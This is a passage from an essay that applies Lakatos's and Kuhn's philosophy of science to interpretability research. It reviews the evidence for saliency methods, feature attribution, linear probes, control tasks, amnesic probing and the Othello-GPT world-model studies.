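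Seven months later, Leavitt and Morcos gave a similar statement as their example of a very weak hypothesis: that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of a network's function. No one can say what evidence would count against it. Predicting that researchers will find such neurons is hardly better, since some would probably turn up by chance. A stronger hypothesis predicts that removing the neurons that respond to curves will lower the network's accuracy on images of round objects, and that removing the more selective neurons will lower it more. It also includes an alternative, that the network relies on directions across many neurons, in which case removing a direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

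Leavitt and Morcos penalised networks during training for having neurons that respond to only some classes of image. The networks mostly worked as well without such neurons, and sometimes better. This is evidence against explanations that depend on single selective neurons, but not against the claim that features are directions. The term "fundamental unit" in *Zoom In* is about as vague as "foundation". Popper would consider that a serious fault, but Lakatos would tolerate it as long as the vague idea kept leading people to precise predictions. Studying circuits can lead to such predictions, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will happen when they edit its weights.

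### Where the reconstruction could be wrong

Nobody has asked the researchers whether they accept these hard cores, and other people could define them differently. Physics has the same problem. Most physicists posit dark matter to explain the motions of galaxies, but some change the law of gravity instead. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) finds it unclear what the hard core of the modified-gravity programme might be, because its theories have so little in common.

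The entry for saliency methods may be too demanding. Many people who use these maps would say they want only a rough hint about where to look. They can make that weaker claim, but then they should stop claiming that the map explains the decision.

The criteria are hard to apply to probing because the meaning of "represent" is disputed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about classifiers that read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell built one in 2023 and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly. They also argued that information inside a model is not a belief unless the model uses it. If representing a property includes using it, no probe can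 test probing's hard core without an intervention.

Mechanistic interpretability may also rest on a deeper assumption than features and circuits. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they learn to generalise. They describe it as a conjecture without which the project would be intractable. If this principle is the hard core, features belong to the protective belt, and the field could drop them and continue.

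It is also unclear whether to judge the whole field or one hypothesis within it. If sparse autoencoders fail, someone who treats superposition and the tools built on it as a separate programme will see a serious setback, while someone who judges the whole field will see an ordinary change to the protective belt. Both views can be reasonable, but it is too easy to credit successes to the field and assign each failure to one hypothesis. A judge has to choose the unit before counting and use the same one for successes and failures.

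### Does the field have a paradigm?

Interpretability researchers who draw on philosophy of science usually choose Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's sense, a paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. A new field starts without one. Once it has one, researchers solve puzzles within it until accumulated failures cause a crisis, which ends when most of them adopt a new paradigm. In 2020 Olah and his co-authors thought interpretability did not yet have a paradigm, with no agreement on what to study or how to evaluate results.

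Lee Sharkey, the first author of the 2025 survey of open problems, disagrees. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things and the practice of disabling a part to see what it does. Sharkey describes two waves within that paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers needed only to show that a network contained interpretable structure. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition and went on to sparse autoencoders. By 2025 Sharkey thought it was in crisis too, because researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature, larger dictionaries split features that smaller ones had kept whole, and attempts to use the features in practice had given mixed results.

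Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, a method developed by Sharkey's own team that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It treats mechanisms, rather than features, as the fundamental unit. On the table's reconstruction, this replaces the hard core. In a comment on the essay, Adam Shai doubted that the difference was so great. Shai changed "parameter" to "activation" in Sharkey's description of the new approach, and the result described the existing approach about as well. Sharkey answered that the method keeps most of the second wave's ideas and is not yet a new wave.

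More worryingly, Shai pointed out that neuroscientists can blame slow progress on how hard it is to measure a living brain, but interpretability researchers can measure and change every number in a network. If the same concepts still don't get them very far, the concepts are more likely to be at fault. This is weak evidence, as Shai said, because a few years is not long. But it does mean that interpretability researchers can't include difficulty of measurement in their protective belt.

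Tan (2024) took the opposite view in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, a year before Sharkey's essay. Tan thought superposition was probably right but not yet well enough supported, and that the idea of features as directions mostly explained results after the fact. When researchers look for a direction and fail to find one, they can't tell whether the idea is wrong or their data were poor. Tan announced a change of research area five months later in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, preferring questions about a model's goals and beliefs to questions about how it stores a particular fact.

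The two disagree less than their titles suggest. Sharkey thinks the field has a paradigm, but he is unhappy with it, and Tan thinks the field has no good one. When Shai asked how the answer should affect a working researcher, Sharkey was not sure it made much difference. Kuhn's stages describe how far researchers agree, but researchers can agree on a mistake or reach a discovery by arguing. Someone deciding what to fund learns more from the field's predictions.

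### Choosing between two explanations

Criteria for whole programmes do not settle which of two particular explanations is better, and this problem has already come up. Two teams explained how the same network carries out the same algorithmic task, and both explanations looked valid, but they contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from this case in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), where they collect from the philosophy of science the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They separate how well an explanation fits the data it was built on from how well it predicts later data:

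accuracy = P(data used to build the explanation | explanation)

fruitfulness = P(later data | explanation)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. Fruitfulness is their version of Lakatos's novel success. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, a demand they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the value of

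log(accuracy) − complexity

With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, a patch that takes 10 extra bits to describe has to make the data at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable to be worth adding. This sets a threshold for ad hoc repairs, but there is no agreed way to measure the complexity of an explanation of a network. The formula also uses only the data that the explanation was built on, so a patch can meet the threshold without predicting anything new.

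Ayonrinde and Jaburi find sparse autoencoders partly ad hoc by these standards. Researchers often enlarge the dictionary, or let more of its entries describe each activation, without a clear justification. Some entries help to reconstruct the activations but barely affect what the model does, so they act as free parameters. The weakness of circuit research is that researchers usually work out one circuit for one task, and have few general laws for predicting which circuits a new network will contain. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a similar complaint about explainable AI in general, whose piecemeal strategy does not show how a system works as a whole. Their complaint is close to Lakatos's objection to strings of unconnected patches.

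Williams and colleagues think some of the field's troubles come from its concepts. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for what it stands for, such as a curve. In Laudan's terms, this ambiguity is a conceptual problem. Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. If networks are similar, a larger dictionary that splits a feature in two need not be a failure.

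They may be right, but the belief is convenient because it implies that an unsolved problem doesn't need solving. They propose instead to judge a set of parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This standard constrains researchers only if they name the purpose before they see which set of parts does well.

### Four tests for the evidence

In practice, the philosophers' criteria come down to four questions that one can ask about a published result.

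*Did the researchers state the prediction before they made the observation?* Few papers in this field register predictions in advance, so we often have to settle for Worrall's weaker condition, that nobody used the result to build the explanation. The distance between the new data and the old also matters. Success on randomly held-out examples is only modestly novel, as Gurnee and Tegmark found when they withheld whole countries from their probe.

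*Does the method give a negative result when there is nothing to find?* A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, so a method that finds the same structure there as in a trained network has not discovered what training produced. However, the control has to suit the claim being tested. Even a random network passes on information about its input, so a probe that reads the word "France" from its activations is working correctly, although this doesn't show that the network learned anything about France.

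*Does the method beat a simpler one?* If a plain classifier or a few well-chosen prompts do the job as well, the explanation adds nothing to that job. Laudan would count this as an anomaly. It weakens a programme's promise more than its hard core, because a correct account of a network may still be a clumsy way to catch a particular fault.

*Can anyone test the repair independently of the failure that prompted it?* Le Verrier's repairs met this criterion because astronomers could look for the planets he proposed. Researchers who enlarge a dictionary because the smaller one missed some features should likewise be able to name a test that could show the larger one is a mistake, besides checking whether it recovers those features.

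## Have saliency methods passed the tests set for them?

Saliency methods have many critics, and most of the criticisms have published replies. To weigh the two sides, we need to know what the scores on a saliency map are, because the best-known methods calculate different things.

### How four methods assign scores

Take a network so small that it has two inputs and multiplies them:

f = x₁ × x₂

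Both inputs are 1, so the network outputs 1. Setting either input to 0 changes the output to 0.

The **plain gradient** is the rate at which the output changes as one input rises. If the output is x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1, each input scores 1. But the gradient can miss an input that matters when the output levels off. Suppose an output rises with an input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

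**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, addresses this problem. The researcher picks a baseline *b* that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, computing the gradient along the way:

score of input *j* = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average gradient for input *j* along the line

With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α). The gradient for x₁ there is α, which averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. Each input therefore gets 0.5, and the scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, a property called completeness. Yet removing either input changes the output by 1, so the 0.5 represents a share of the credit and poorly predicts the effect of removal.

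**SHAP** uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It starts with every input at its baseline value, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in output. If x₁ is switched first, the output doesn't change until x₂ is switched too, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets it all. SHAP averages over all orders, which again gives 0.5 each. Twenty inputs have more than two billion billion orders, so in practice the software uses a sample of them.

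**Layerwise relevance propagation** (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. Operations other than addition need special rules. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a half-rule for products, which gives each factor half the relevance, so x₁ and x₂ again get 0.5 each.

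The methods stop agreeing if the network computes x₁² × x₂ instead. Integrated gradients then gives the inputs 2/3 and 1/3, SHAP gives them 1/2 each, and the plain gradient gives them 2 and 1. Removing either input still changes the output by 1. These calculations are all correct, and nothing in the network makes one set of shares the right one, although saliency researchers assume that each input has a share they can calculate.

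### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on the idea that scrambling a network should change its maps. In the first, they replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For the largest network, Inception v3, this took 17 steps. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

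Maps from the plain gradient changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass and produces crisp, attractive pictures, stayed the same even when no learned weights were left. In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that networks could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no information from any network, produced similar pictures.

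The result for integrated gradients depended on whether one kept the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. Sundararajan and Taly replied that the method passes if one keeps the signs. That is fair, but it does not help someone looking at a heat map that shows only the size of the scores.

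Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that even a good method could fail on these images. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map of that network would then show the digit too. They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps for the trained and random networks should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the random one.

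So guided backpropagation's maps do depend on the network. But Yona and Greenfeld showed this with images they had designed to have a known right answer. A user with an ordinary photograph of one centred object still can't tell whether the map reflects the network or just the photograph.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a fault in the scoring. The usual measure of similarity between two maps is very low when the maps are unrelated, so a method that produced random dots would get an excellent score. The scrambling also leaves a lot intact, because the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image and many networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder's team randomised one late layer of such a network, its outputs stayed correlated with the old ones, so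 a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

They also tested the methods on 1,000 photographs by blurring the regions each method ranked highest and recording how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which nearly reverses the earlier ranking. Most of these researchers had helped to invent LRP. They acknowledge that half-blurred photographs are unlike anything the network saw in training. An edge detector would have been a useful control here too, since blurring removes edges. They recommend using randomisation to check whether a map responds to the network at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

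Researchers have been slow to change their practice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the 2018 procedure to check a new image classifier's maps and compares them without their signs, which Binder and colleagues had specifically advised against.

### Finding shortcuts

Saliency maps have also had successes that their critics need to explain. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to examine a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. The heat maps highlighted a photographer's copyright tag, which appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the team removed the tag, the classifier stopped labelling the picture as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car as a horse.

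In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but much worse on those from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the lettering that marks the left or right side of the body. When the researchers altered such details, the networks' scores changed.

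In both cases the map led to the prediction that changing a particular corner of the picture would change the answer, and that prediction could have failed. Nobody had designed the method around copyright tags, so the first case satisfies even Lakatos's early, strict definition of a novel fact. In the X-ray case, researchers already knew from poor results at other hospitals that something was wrong, and the maps helped them identify the problem.

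Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how often saliency maps miss a shortcut or invent one, which can't be learned from published successes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted shortcuts by marking one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They could then compare models that relied on the mark with models that ignored it.

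The maps did fairly well at showing the tag when the researchers knew to look for it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to a perfect map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps of models that ignored the tag also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so someone checking one of these models could easily have wrongly concluded that it relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

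An engineer usually doesn't know what the shortcut is. To test whether maps help then, the team asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely not fit for use) to 5 (definitely fit). The median rating for faulty models was 4 without explanations and 3 with maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models, even when they had been warned about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names.

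Other experiments with people have been just as discouraging. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2017 study in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers about an image, and a 2020 study in which they helped only slightly.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain the information even if people can't see it. For each of three planted marks, they trained 100 networks that relied on the mark and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heat maps. The classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on networks it had not seen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that the maps depend on what a network has learned. The result is less useful to an engineer, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the fault it was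 looking for, and building such a detector therefore requires already knowing the shortcut.

### When the maps disagree

People who use several saliency methods also have to decide which one to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

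The researchers measured such conflicts in several ways. The simplest is the overlap between the *k* most important inputs according to each method:

agreement = number of inputs in both top-*k* lists / *k*

They applied their measures to six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the kind of model or data. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

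A conflict between methods does not necessarily mean that one has failed, because a gradient and a Shapley value are answers to different questions. But users then have to know which question they are asking, and most of these professionals apparently did not.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes to train the model itself so that the explanation methods agree. This resembles the ad hoc repairs Lakatos criticised, because explanations can be made to agree without being correct. The repair could still be useful if it makes the network closer to linear around each input, since the methods disagree less on a linear model. To show that it is useful, someone would have to change the inputs and check whether the agreed scores predict the effects better than the earlier scores did.

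### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that a large class of methods cannot solve these problems, though methods outside that class might. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the inputs do not interact, each gets the score it would get on its own.

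In a model with one input, completeness alone causes the problem, because it requires the score to equal f(x) − f(b), the output at x minus the output at the baseline. The output could be rising, falling or flat at x with the same score, because all three curves can pass through the same two points. A loan applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether a higher income would help.

The general theorem needs two further premises. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image does. And the set of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the input and bend as needed further away, which is true of ordinary neural networks. Then any rule for inferring the model's nearby behaviour from the scores satisfies

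sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent. Each is taken for the model on which it is lowest. Tossing a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference, taking Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. The theorem shows that the scores alone can't guarantee this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

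Real networks may be easier to explain than the worst case, so the team tested the methods on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method worked on the images. The image test may be too harsh, since it assessed single pixels and few people read a heat map one pixel at a time.

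The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes to the input. Users can also change the input and run the model again, which is slow but answers their question. Bilodeau's team calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, as long as the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

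### Did the repairs predict anything?

Integrated gradients fixed the plain gradient's failure on outputs that level off, and its inventors defended it with axioms they said any good method should satisfy. An axiom can rule out a method, but satisfying it does not ensure that the method predicts how the model's output will change when someone edits an input. One of the axioms, completeness, made the scores look like a proper account of the output, but it later became a premise of the theorem against them. By 2020, Leavitt and Morcos had noticed that researchers kept exposing a weakness in one method and designing a sturdier one, in which others then found a weakness.

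One response to the theorems looks better. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups can succeed. In the example of x₁ × x₂, a score of 1 for the pair correctly predicts the effect of removing both. Scoring groups changes what the method claims, and anyone can test the new claim by removing the group.

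New variants for language models usually come with a different kind of evidence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the words a model has already generated as well as through the prompt. In tests that disturb the highest-scoring words and measure the effect, its method beat the methods it builds on in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses similar tests, which delete either the top-ranked words or everything else. Both variants could have failed these tests, so the results are some evidence in their favour, but outperforming earlier methods doesn't show that either is good enough to rely on.

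The tests also vary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One checks only whether the scores add up to the change in output, so complete methods, which have this property by definition, pass it automatically.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly. It counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of specified input changes to within a stated margin, and only if the model's training prepared it for such changes. The second condition addresses the old complaint about blurred photographs. It also requires developers to plan for explanation during training, which rules out most existing networks.

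Researchers have meanwhile extended attribution from pixels and words to the inside of networks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 sparse autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated weakly with the size of the effect (0.256) but not with its direction (−0.054). This is a serious weakness, because it means the scores can't show whether a feature pushes an answer up or down. The weights of a simple linear probe, which needs less compute, partly made up for it, with a correlation of 0.410 for direction.

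### LRP inside other methods

The most interesting recent use of a saliency technique is in the J-lens, a tool with a different purpose. It reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers using gradients computed backwards from the last layer. In early layers it often produces meaningless fragments of text, either because those layers contain nothing that this kind of lens could read or because errors build up as the gradients are computed backwards.

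The R-lens is based on the assumption that the second explanation is correct. It is the J-lens with LRP's rules, including the half-rule for products, applied during the backward calculation. With this change, the early layers were readable. At the word "Jordan" in a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens shows it only at layer 20. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on all but the smallest models, and its advantage grew with model size.

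"Basketball" might be only a word that often appears near "Jordan", so the developers tested whether the models used what the lens found. They removed the corresponding directions from the activations while the models answered 30 questions that required an intermediate step. In nearly all the models, this reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens directions did. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since built the same rules into the J++ lens, which also fits separate maps to different groups of activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their preliminary results, it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor.

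LRP's inventors did not foresee this use in 2015, so its success here counts in favour of their rules for passing signals backwards. That success is not evidence for the saliency programme's hard core, because neither lens divides responsibility for an answer among the words of a prompt.

### The verdict under the four tests

The copyright tag and the X-ray markings are real predictive successes and should count in the methods' favour, but both depended on researchers who treated the map as a hypothesis and tested it by editing the images. People who had only the maps mostly failed to reject faulty models. The record on negative controls is also poor, because several methods highlighted a hospital tag that the model ignored. But it is less damning than the 2018 paper suggested, since guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the network.

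Saliency methods do worst when compared with simpler ones. Most users mainly want to know what would happen if an input were different, and changing the input and running the model again is a more reliable way to find out than SHAP or integrated gradients. This can take a lot of compute when there are thousands of inputs, and a quick saliency map is then a reasonable way to decide which to change first.

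Most of the repairs were designed to answer the latest objection and were tested mainly against earlier methods. Group scores and the stricter definition of faithfulness are exceptions, but neither has yet led to a discovery comparable to the copyright tag. The programme is degenerating in Lakatos's sense as an attempt to explain decisions by dividing responsibility among parts of the input. Its maps take only seconds to compute and are still useful when someone is going to test the ideas drawn from them.

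## Did probing recover from the finding that probes can learn the answer themselves?

Unlike a saliency map, which is computed directly from the network it describes, a probe has its own weights, learned from labelled examples. It may therefore learn to work out an answer that the network never computed. Researchers saw this risk early but took a few years to measure it.

### How to train and score a linear probe

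Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the standard recipe. The probe turns the activations *h* recorded at one layer into a probability for each label:

probabilities = softmax(W*h* + b)

Softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, W and b, and the researcher then tests the probe on inputs that were not used in training.

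Alain and Bengio attached probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe on the raw pixels got 99 per cent of the photographs wrong, while one on the last block of layers got 31 per cent wrong. The later layers hold the information in a more usable form. They cannot contain more of it, because each layer works only from the output of earlier ones. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same picture printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could not recognise the lion from it in time to run away.

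A probe could score well even on an untrained network. On handwritten digits, the network's random layers cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit random labels, which would make its score meaningless.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes random labels on purpose. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, whose activations let probes identify parts of speech very accurately. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

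selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. ELMo may still represent them, because a probe that can memorise the answer may have read it from the network instead. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3).

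Selectivity could also support a finding that accuracy alone left in doubt. A linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 on a version whose context-reading layers were untrained, so judged by accuracy, training seemed to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words, and that the probe on the trained layer had to use something ELMo had learned.

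The control can overstate how much a probe learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, although a separate test had suggested that it learned unusually little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that such success must come entirely from the probe. Activations also help, because they show which word is present.

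Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat these controls.

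### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a more general repair. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. This is 3 bits when *p* is 1/8 and almost nothing when the probe is nearly certain. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice has to pay for that too:

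description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

A probe that memorises thousands of random tags needs many precisely set weights, so it takes many bits to send. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe's accuracy was fairly close on the two tasks, at 97.5 per cent for parts of speech and 91.9 for random tags. But the description length was 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 for random tags, or roughly 0.09 and 0.5 bits per word. At the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3 against 93.7), yet the random tags still took more bits.

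Researchers had previously exposed memorisation by shrinking the probe or giving it less training data, but they had to choose by hand how far to go. Voita and Titov explained why both methods worked: a simple rule can express a strong regularity, and a probe can learn it from a few examples. They also calculated the length in a second way, in which Alice sends the labels in batches and both sides retrain the probe after each one. This gave 96 and 515 kilobits. The two calculations agreed, and the lengths depended on the probe's settings less than accuracy does. Either test could have failed, so the repair was not ad hoc. But it still measured only how easily an outsider can read a property, and a network may ignore information that is easy to read.

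### Removing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks use the information that probes find. They used BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

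| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT seems to rely on parts of speech, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. It did not rely on where phrases start, although a probe could predict this quite well. The last row shows why the random control matters. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

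In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts did lower accuracy, but by less than one percentage point. The experiment shows that a probe's success in reading information doesn't establish that later layers depend on it. But BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, or in a form that linear probes miss.

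This repair let researchers test probing's hard core even on the view that a model represents a property only if it uses it. It also led to a new result that was awkward for earlier probing papers, which suggests that the researchers were not just protecting the method.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as E3 and D6, with no board or rules. The move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers withheld every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate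 on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. To test whether the network used this information about the board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

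Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". This counted against the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, which linear probing and much of mechanistic interpretability rely on. Neel Nanda then looked for a linear representation, and reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core results took about 20 hours. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the useful fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe had been right on 75 per cent of squares with the labels "black", "white" and "empty". With "mine", "yours" and "empty", it was right on 99.6 per cent, according to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

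A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = *m* × *t*

where +1 means black. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from these two numbers even if it can read both perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The worry was partly right, since the probe may well have done this last multiplication itself, but the network had done the rest.

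Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they pushed the activations in the "mine" direction. This cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was about as good as the more complicated edits had achieved. When they erased a disc instead, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

Nanda's position was a bit like Le Verrier's. When an observation seemed to contradict the core hypothesis, Nanda kept the hypothesis and blamed an auxiliary assumption, the choice of labels. The linear code Nanda predicted was unknown at the time, so it is a novel fact even in Lakatos's early, strict sense. But the hypothesis implied only that a linear code existed for some set of labels, not which set. If "mine" and "yours" had failed, a researcher could have kept trying other labels indefinitely.

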